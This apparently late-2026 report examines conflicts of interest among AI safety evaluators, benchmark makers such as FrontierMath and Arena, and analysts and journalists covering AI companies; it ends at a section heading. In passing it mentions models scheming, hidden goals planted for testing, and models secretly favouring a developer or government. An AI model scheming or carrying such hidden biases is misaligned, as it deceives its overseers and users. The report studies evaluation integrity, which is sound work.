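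Within three weeks the two organisations were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo had negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator without that right might have to keep quiet in a similar dispute or break its contract.

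The promise of better access later can also put pressure on an evaluator. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with "broader and deeper" access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its report on the pilot while it negotiates the next assessment. It has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers should at least be able to tell if the assessment was narrow.

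### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. An evaluator could publish its work for non-commercial research purposes, but only after submitting it to OpenAI and getting written approval. The contracts defined confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the contract terms.

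OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it pointed to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that had come out after such a review. But the published excerpts did not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so under their wording it could also have refused approval because it disliked a finding.

METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

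The companies still had considerable power over what readers learned. Any of them could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out before the list of four was published. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

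METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the process and smaller decisions, such as how often it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Whether to cut a weak and marginal claim is a close call, and Moore and colleagues would expect a professional to lean towards a client in such cases without noticing. Any careful editor might cut such a claim, but an equally weak one that was favourable to the lab might have been kept. Leaving out comparisons also makes it impossible for the public to reward a safer lab, because they don't know which one it is. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

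The terms of OpenAI's embedded programme are in some ways better than those of its 2025 contract. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm the information, Apollo can say so.

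Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to similar redactions, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give companies this time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before the company fixes it. The case for delay is weaker when assessors find that a company's safety claim was wrong.

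| Arrangement | Money | Free resources | Control over the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Offered to all assessors | Credits for using models | OpenAI must approve publication in writing |
| METR's report on four labs, 2026 | None from labs | Tokens and model access | Labs could redact or leave silently, but not veto the report |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, 2026 | Apollo generally asks for market rates | Tools and computing | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
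| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, 2026 | None for the pilot | Computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Brundage and colleagues observe that labs usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment and rarely make it public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Even the existence of a lab's relationship with an evaluator may be confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which METR applies to its relationships with labs and its funding as well as to technical information.

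### Staff, shares and joint research

Evaluators and labs recruit from the same small group of people. METR competes directly with labs for researchers and has described pay at AI companies as "skyrocketing". People also often move from labs to evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Apollo's first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, both used to work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Such people know how labs work and what they might hide, but they may also have friends at the labs or own shares in them.

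Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, says that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister runs the lab being assessed and, during the evaluation, offers him a job at four times his salary, plus shares.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo addresses share ownership more directly by requiring staff with a financial interest to stand aside. METR bans donations from lab employees, but the ban isn't designed to address share ownership and, as worded, would not stop a former employee who still owns shares from donating.

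Joint research creates a different problem, because a researcher who helped to improve a safeguard may be reluctant to conclude that it failed. Few outsiders, however, are better placed to judge it. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Apollo is now supposed to assess OpenAI's claim that its training did not encourage such behaviour. An older Apollo document describes testing one of OpenAI's products before launch and advising on the section on deceptive models in an AI lab's policy.

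### Government evaluators

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), so no lab can threaten its income. On its website, UK AISI argues that outside evaluations are often more legitimate because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test for. In the same passage, it describes evaluators as a "constructive partner" to labs. Being both independent and a partner can be difficult, because an evaluator that embarrasses a lab may get less access next time. The institute also spreads its influence through other evaluators. It helps fund METR and has hired Apollo to develop tests for deception.

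The US government's evaluator, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has less money and less protection from politicians. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

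Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the tech industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an earlier report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

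None of these reports shows that anyone has changed a finding, but they suggest that CAISSI's staff have little protection if someone tries. While the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether a finding has been changed. Labs also have an interest in how strong the centre is. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may sincerely want competent testing, prefer a single friendly federal tester, or both.

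Dillingham and two colleagues identify a conflict that comes mainly from testers' ties to the government rather than to the labs. The federal agencies that test models belong to the executive branch, which also buys from the labs and regulates them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four labs worth up to $200 million each. The executive branch also controls export licences for AI chips and can bring antitrust cases. Its testers have good reason to check whether a model secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to check whether it secretly favours the president or a government department. A lab hoping to win a contract might build in a bias towards the government without being asked. Dillingham and colleagues offer no evidence that any lab has done this, but the conflict exists whether or not one has. They want Congress to set up its own team of testers.

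### What donors want

Philanthropy frees an evaluator from needing lab fees, but donors have interests of their own. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave Apollo $1,535,480 to get started and then another $2,178,700, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. Both grants came from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. A funder that already thinks AI could be catastrophic is likely to reward alarming results and to choose evaluators who share its view. METR also warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than humans.

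That concern may be correct, and people who take a danger seriously are more likely to look for it, but it also affects which other dangers they look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. If most donors care about rogue AI agents, evaluators may produce many honest reports on that subject and few on, say, faulty medical advice.

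Some donors have also invested in labs. In 2021, Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn had led its first funding round and that Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt were among the other investors. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. METR lists Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, among its supporters, along with donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Tallinn on his giving. These investors may no longer hold their stakes, and Tallinn has long warned about the dangers of AI. Still, METR's ban on donations from lab employees does not mention investors, who may have much more money at stake. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for allowing evaluators' donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

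Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could conflict with their work. The list covers relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and staff must update it at least once a year. This requirement deals with favouritism in choosing grantees, but a grant-maker still has an interest in seeing its main worry confirmed.

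The interests of donors and labs sometimes align. A report that a model can do days of skilled work without help may alarm a donor and impress a lab's investors. An evaluator under pressure from both could therefore overstate both what models can do and how well labs control them.

### Is there evidence of actual bias?

The public evidence is mixed and limited to a few incidents. METR's admission that it left out some unflattering claims is the clearest sign that a relationship affected a published text, though METR says the omissions did not change its conclusions. Evaluators have also published things that labs may not have welcomed. NPR reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation. Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI while Apollo staff were supposed to be working there. An evaluator might publish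 such things and still be a little too lenient on average, just as some affiliated stock analysts occasionally recommended selling.

Some studies of stock analysts drew on more than 100,000 ratings. METR, by contrast, lists two reviews of labs' safety work from October 2025. One covered a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, and the other covered OpenAI's method for estimating how dangerous an openly released model could become. Because the reviews covered different subjects, averaging their verdicts would not mean much.

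Unpublished work makes the problem worse. Researchers can't count assessments that companies quietly withdrew from, findings covered by non-disclosure agreements, or results about internal-only models. If most of the missing findings are bad, the public record will be too favourable.

There is also no agreed outcome to compare a safety verdict with. Unlike an analyst's "buy" rating, which does not stop a share from falling, a safety warning can lead the lab to prevent the predicted harm. If an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw and the lab fixes it, nothing bad happens, and someone looking back might conclude that the evaluator was alarmist. The lab may also change the model between testing and release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

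It is also hard to find unconflicted evaluators for comparison. University researchers who test only public models may have no relationship with the lab, but they also see less. If their reports were harsher than METR's, METR might have wanted to stay on good terms with the lab, or it might have seen safeguards the academics didn't know about. Michaely and Womack could settle a similar question about underwriters by looking at later returns, but there is no similar way to check safety verdicts.

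### How a study could measure it

Researchers could plant faults in models, as in the hidden-goal experiment, so that the right answer is known. They could, for example, prepare 20 versions of a model, each with several faults of varying severity, such as a hidden goal or a safeguard that fails in certain conditions. They would then recruit evaluation teams and give them all the same access, time and pay.

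The only difference would be how teams get their next assignment. For half of them, chosen at random, the company that supplied the model reads the report and decides whether to invite the team back. For the rest, a lottery decides. Judges who don't know which group a report came from then record how many of the planted faults it includes and how serious it makes them sound. If the teams that depend on the company for an invitation report fewer faults, or describe the same faults more gently, the wish for future access is the likely cause.

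The judges should score each team's private draft as well as its public report. A fault that appears in neither version suggests that the team missed it or decided early to leave it out. A fault that appears only in the draft suggests that it was dropped from the report during review. The researchers could also include some models with no planted faults, to check whether teams without a stake in pleasing the company raise more false alarms.

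With so few specialist evaluators available, the study could probably detect a large bias but not a small one. Suppose teams in the lottery group report 60% of serious faults and the others report 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 350 independent observations. Detecting a drop from 80% to 50% would take only about 80 observations. Planting several faults in each model helps, but not as much as adding independent observations, because a team that misses one fault is more likely to miss the others.

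The experiment would also be somewhat artificial. With openly available models, researchers wouldn't need a lab's cooperation, but a researcher playing the part of a lab can't offer early access to the next frontier model or a highly paid job. The measured effect might therefore be smaller than the real one.

A cheaper study could use documents that already exist or soon will. METR wrote private reports for four labs before its public one, and OpenAI's board committee is due to receive Transluce's complete findings. Someone with permission to read both versions could count the findings that are missing or milder in the public one, and check whether this happens more often to unfavourable findings. The study would miss anything the evaluators had already left out of the private report, which they also wrote for readers at the lab.

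## Are AI benchmarks and leaderboards independent of the labs they rank?

Some benchmark makers depend on labs for money, as safety evaluators depend on them for access. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a well-known set of mathematics problems, and could see most of the answers. Arena, which ranks models by public vote, sells evaluations to labs it ranks. Benchmark scores still seem harder to manipulate than safety reports, because a computer or a crowd of voters produces them. Nobody has shown that either benchmark's maker falsified a score.

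A benchmark maker can favour a lab without falsifying anything. It can show the lab the questions early, so the lab can train a model on similar ones and get a score that overstates how well the model handles new problems. It can let the lab test many versions privately and enter the best, or decide which results to publish. It can also agree to test settings that suit the lab, since a model often scores higher with more computing time, better software tools or several attempts at each question.

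### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems for it, so that models could not have been trained on them. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved just over 25%. OpenAI's role in funding the benchmark became public only with that announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

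Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, set out the terms of the deal. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of the test while competing against companies that had no access to it.

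Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal publicly who had paid. It asked before the November launch but did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many of them did not know.

Epoch's staff said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether a lab keeps such a promise, and even a lab that does could benefit from having the problems. For example, its engineers could use the scores to choose between versions of a model.

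Problems that a lab has never seen provide a better check. Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4, with 48 unpublished problems. OpenAI has 28 of them, and Epoch withholds the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once in two runs, including five that OpenAI had never seen. The model solved 25% of the unseen problems and 11% of the others. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it owned, one would expect the opposite. With so few solved problems, though, the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage.

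In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems rather than 25%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have got a higher score because it used better supporting software, more computing time or a different set of problems (an earlier set of 180, where Epoch used 290), according to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Dataconomy points out that OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

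The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for cost and everyday usefulness, Candid.Technology reports. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning test, also found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. The 25% score may well have been accurate for the model and settings OpenAI used, but it was a poor guide to how the released model would perform.

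Epoch AI promised in January 2025 to disclose industry funding and data access from the start of future projects. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now carries a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Such errors can favour a sponsor with access to the official solutions, because it can find out when its model was right and the benchmark was wrong, while its competitors see only a lower score.

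### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its results and the strength of its opponents. If two models have scores A and B, the first should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) of their contests. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

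In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model did very well on the Arena leaderboard, but Meta had entered an experimental version customised to appeal to voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said it was updating its policies and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million Arena votes and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena let developers test unreleased models anonymously and withhold the scores of those they dropped. By the researchers' count, Meta tested 27 models this way between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 and universities tested none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began investigating after Arena seemed to be showing a Cohere model to voters less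 often than other companies' models.

Testing many versions and picking the best score helps a lab even if all the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. If a lab entered 27 identical copies with that margin of error, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. Scores vary more when the versions differ. For example, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

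Arena disputed much of the paper.

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who could test privately | A few favoured companies, under an unstated policy | Any developer, under a policy published in March 2024 |
| Gain from private tests | 50 to 100 points in simulations | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then shrinking to zero |
| Identical copies | Different scores and ranks | Scores within the margin of error |
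| Open models' share of the data | 8.9% for fully open-source models, 29.7% for models with only their weights public | 40.9% for all open models |
| Training on Arena's data | Win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test, ArenaHard | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it is not the Arena |

Arena is right that the identical copies' scores are statistically indistinguishable, but a lab still gains if it can publish the higher one. Arena and the paper have little real disagreement about open models, since the paper's two categories for them add up to 38.6%.

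Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the gain from luck. The simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper also gives two figures that are hard to reconcile: 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 versions in another. The effect of luck fades as new visitors vote on the released model. But labs want a high rank at launch, and Arena at the time published a score after 2,000 votes, including those cast before the release.

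Fresh votes don't remove the advantage a lab gains by picking the version voters like best. Arena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps labs find their best models. But a model that pleases Arena's visitors may be no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena's data did little to improve performance on other tasks.

Arena has since changed several rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treats the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that it had quietly stopped showing, compared with 47 on its official list. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

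The researchers had also asked Arena to limit private tests, perhaps to three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena did neither. Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its score is final.

Arena has become a large business. It incorporated in April 2025 and began selling evaluations to labs and other companies that September. Its annualised revenue grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. They pay for private analysis, not for a place on the public leaderboard, but Arena still earns money from companies it ranks. Audit firms that sold consulting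 to their audit clients had a similar conflict.

Arena's investors may also have conflicts. In October 2026, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million investment that valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed had led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI. Because they backed rival labs, they would gain from different rankings, but both gain if labs keep buying Arena's evaluations.

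### Scale AI

Scale AI sells labs human-made data for training models. In 2024 it also began publishing rankings, the SEAL leaderboards, based on private questions. The labs it ranked were already its customers, so it had a reason to please them.

In June 2025 Meta, whose models appeared in the rankings, paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but stayed on Scale's board. Within days, Google, a major customer, was reportedly planning to cut ties with Scale. The new chief executive, Jason Droege, said Scale was still an independent company.

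Meta's shares in Scale reportedly carried no voting rights, which limits its control over the company, but Scale still has a reason to keep its largest investor happy. None of this shows that Scale changed a ranking. Researchers could look for bias by comparing how Meta's models ranked on Scale's leaderboards and on others, before and after Meta bought its shares.

### Do labs report higher scores than outsiders?

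The gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 is a single case. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no other score to compare it with.

Where more than one party had reported a score, the scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. In a narrower group of 181 comparisons between separate organisations that had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 cases, or 52%.

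These figures give the size of the differences but not their direction, so they don't show that developers systematically report higher scores than outsiders. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, and honest testers can get different results with different settings.

Readers can seldom check whether test settings explain a difference between a developer's score and an outsider's. In 180 cases where both had reported a score, developers gave none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Outsiders gave 17% of these details on average.

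Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, which test whether models can complete multi-step tasks, but only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. These results come partly from public leaderboards, so the percentages may understate how often a lab's own announcement is the only source.

Researchers could check whether labs inflate their scores by repeating the labs' tests with the same model versions and settings and seeing whether the labs' own scores are usually higher. This would still miss any benchmark on which a lab did badly and didn't publish its score.

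### How benchmark makers are funded

Epoch AI publishes a list of its larger donors and clients. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The list also includes work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and one of OpenAI's entries for 2026 is an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch gives amounts for most donations but not for this work, so readers can't calculate what share of its income comes from labs. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners.

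Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio. This gives it a small financial interest in the industry's success, whichever lab is ahead.

Arena's policy explains how it selects models and shares data with developers, but does not name its paying customers or disclose how much they pay. Design Arena, a smaller leaderboard with about ten employees, earns most of its revenue by selling private evaluations and preference data to AI developers, according to the market research firm Sacra. A few large customers provide most of that revenue, so losing one could seriously harm the business.

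Academic researchers can have ties to labs too. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford co-wrote papers with Singh and colleagues and with Reuel and colleagues, and in the later paper he discloses that his funders include OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Both papers nevertheless criticise how large developers test their models or report the results.

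## How conflicted are the analysts and commentators who cover AI companies?

SpaceX, which owns the frontier AI lab xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. When the banks that handled the sale published their first research in July, almost all of them told investors to buy. Outside researchers disagreed with one another, and one valued the shares at less than half the offer price. Underwriters' analysts behaved similarly in the 1990s. But SpaceX is only one company, and nobody knows yet who was right about its shares.

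Research firms, journalists, newsletter writers and academics also have ties to AI companies, and the rules for bank analysts don't cover most of them. The ties are easier to document than their effect on what people write. Having a stake also doesn't always make someone less accurate. In a recent scoring of AI forecasts, the leaders of AI companies did better than skilled forecasters who had little to gain.

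### Banks that sell AI companies' shares

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as its banks (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026). The company said at the time that it had not decided when to go ahead (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

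Goldman and Morgan Stanley also led SpaceX's sale, along with Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan. Another 18 banks took part, according to 赵's report for a Chinese financial news site, *静默期一结束，华尔街便迫不及待唱多SpaceX*. An analyst at Goldman or Morgan Stanley therefore covers one client while colleagues work for that client's competitor. The analyst might have no reason to prefer either company, but could upset both by writing that the whole AI industry is overvalued.

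SpaceX's banks waited 25 days after the listing to publish research. Troise reported in *Wall Street banks are sky-high about SpaceX, but investors remain cautious* (2026) that almost all of those that then published recommended the shares and expected the price to pass $200 within 12 to 18 months. The price had closed at $160.42 the day before. 杨 collected most of the outside estimates in the table when trading began in June, in *华尔街对历史性SpaceX IPO极端两极分化！目标价60-190美元*.

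| Who made the estimate | Value or target per share |
|---|---|
| Lead banks, July | Goldman Sachs $205, JPMorgan $225, Morgan Stanley $300 |
| Other banks that published at the same time | UBS $210, Raymond James $800 |
| Other researchers, June and July | Morningstar $60, Aswath Damodaran of New York University $99, CFRA $115, MoffettNathanson $131, New Street Research $165, Oppenheimer $190 |

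The median estimate from the three lead banks is 40% above the closing price, while the median from six outside researchers is 23% below it. This comparison is rough. Journalists tend to report the most striking estimates, so these may not represent either group. Some of the outsiders estimated what a share was worth in June, while the banks forecast a price more than a year away. This difference in timing explains only a little of the gap, because growth of 10% a year for 18 months would raise the outsiders' median from $123 to $142. Because 23 banks took part in the sale, few large ones remained outside it, so the comparison group is mostly smaller firms, which may differ from the banks in other ways.

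The banks had plenty of room for judgement. 杨 reported in June that Goldman expected SpaceX to have revenue of $474 billion in 2030. In July, Morgan Stanley forecast only $319 billion for that year, but its target price was $95 higher than Goldman's. It may have expected larger profits or faster growth after 2030, and Goldman may have changed its forecast by July. Morgan Stanley also gave a pessimistic value of $75 and an optimistic value of $600, a range wide enough to include almost any outcome.

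SpaceX's shares passed $200 in their first week and were trading around $150 when the banks' ratings came out. Michaely and Womack followed recommendations for a year, so a similar test of these ratings won't be possible until mid-2027. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of affiliated and unaffiliated analysts' ratings of AI companies.

Anthropic's banks have not had time to publish much. If they wait as long as SpaceX's did, their first ratings will appear around 14 December. Independent research firms were enthusiastic before the listing. Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research rated the shares a "buy", according to Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic’s Stock Receives Buy Rating Ahead Of IPO*. Research firms set targets of up to $105 but disagreed about what the shares were worth and when to buy them, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic尚未上市便获“买入”评级 机构目标价最高达105美元* (2026). Anthropic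 then priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Rogers's *Anthropic makes mega $81B IPO* (2026). Underwriting fees can't explain optimism at firms that don't underwrite, but those firms may still want access to Anthropic's managers.

Large clients can also restrict their bankers' other work. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic kept the bankers on its share sale from working for OpenAI for six months. The restriction may protect Anthropic's secrets, but it doesn't protect readers of the banks' research.

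Lending creates similar conflicts. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI. According to 杨, in *报道：OpenAI年化经常性收入逼近700亿美元，甲骨文股价一度涨超8%*, Reuters reported that Oracle might delay or abandon one that involved about $20 billion of financing. A bank that arranges such a loan wants to please its client. It also needs other investors to believe that OpenAI will pay its bills, because otherwise it may be unable to sell them the loan.

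### Research firms, publishers and newsletters

The US rules on equity research apply to analysts at brokers, but not to journalists, podcast hosts, professors or research firms that aren't part of a broker. Under US law, anyone a company pays to promote its shares must disclose the payment. But that requirement doesn't cover a columnist who simply owns the shares or wants another interview with the chief executive, and it has little bearing on someone who writes about how safe or capable a lab's models are.

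A publisher can also benefit financially when its readers trade. The German site wallstreetONLINE belongs to the same group as the broker Smartbroker+. Its article *Anthropic bekommt erste Kaufempfehlung* (2026), about the first "buy" rating for Anthropic, appeared below an advertisement offering €50 of Anthropic stock to anyone who opened a Smartbroker+ account. The rating came from an outside analyst, but the group had a commercial reason to publicize it.

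#### Technology research firms

Companies that buy software often consult firms such as Gartner, which rank suppliers. Gartner also sells research and advice to the suppliers. In 2014 the network software company NetScout sued Gartner, alleging that Gartner ranked it poorly because it did not buy enough of Gartner's services. Gartner denied this. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in 2020 because the law protects rankings as opinions, so the court did not have to decide whether payments affected them. An earlier lawsuit by another supplier, ZL Technologies, also failed.

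Some technology news sites also have research businesses. SiliconANGLE belongs to the same group as theCUBE, which produces research and covers companies' events. In October 2026, Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* reported on the site that shares in Oracle had fallen 5.5% in a day and shares in CoreWeave, a computing supplier, had fallen 8%. The article appeared below banners for theCUBE's coverage of CoreWeave and Oracle events. Wheatley described the falls plainly, so the relationship did not keep this bad news from readers, but one article isn't enough to tell whether the site is generally gentler with these companies.

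#### News publishers

Several publishers license their articles to labs. The Associated Press signed a deal with OpenAI in 2023, and the Financial Times and News Corp followed in 2024. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 OpenAI also agreed to fund Axios newsrooms in four US cities. The New York Times has the opposite interest because it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023.

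Publishers with these ties still run criticism. In his AP article on OpenAI's filing, O'Brien quoted Nate Elliott of the research firm Emarketer, who called it a "precarious moment" for OpenAI because the company seemed to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. AP licenses news to OpenAI, and so does Axel Springer, the German publisher that bought Emarketer in 2016.

Research on advertising suggests that the effect of such income varies between publications. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found that three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that advertised with them. They found no such link at the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Researchers could study licensing similarly, by measuring how an outlet's coverage of a lab changed after the two signed a deal and comparing that with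 the change over the same period at outlets that never signed one.

#### Newsletters and podcasts

Independent writers often have closer ties to the companies they cover than a newspaper would allow, although many disclose them. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer and co-hosts the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, has disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic. The podcast also reminds listeners that the newspaper is suing OpenAI. These ties could give the programme reason to favour Anthropic and criticise OpenAI.

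Two newsletters on AI forecasting show ties to companies that sell AI products but are not frontier labs. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he concluded that they had nearly caught up, and disclosed that he had been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. He had other evidence for changing his mind, since AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public tournament and the Forecasting Research Institute had found them statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans.

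Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, disclosed that the company FutureSearch had offered to let him try its product and write about it. He also repeated founders' accounts of enormous trading profits, including one founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million, and said he believed them. Readers can't easily check these accounts, as they could a tournament result.

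### Academics who take money from AI companies

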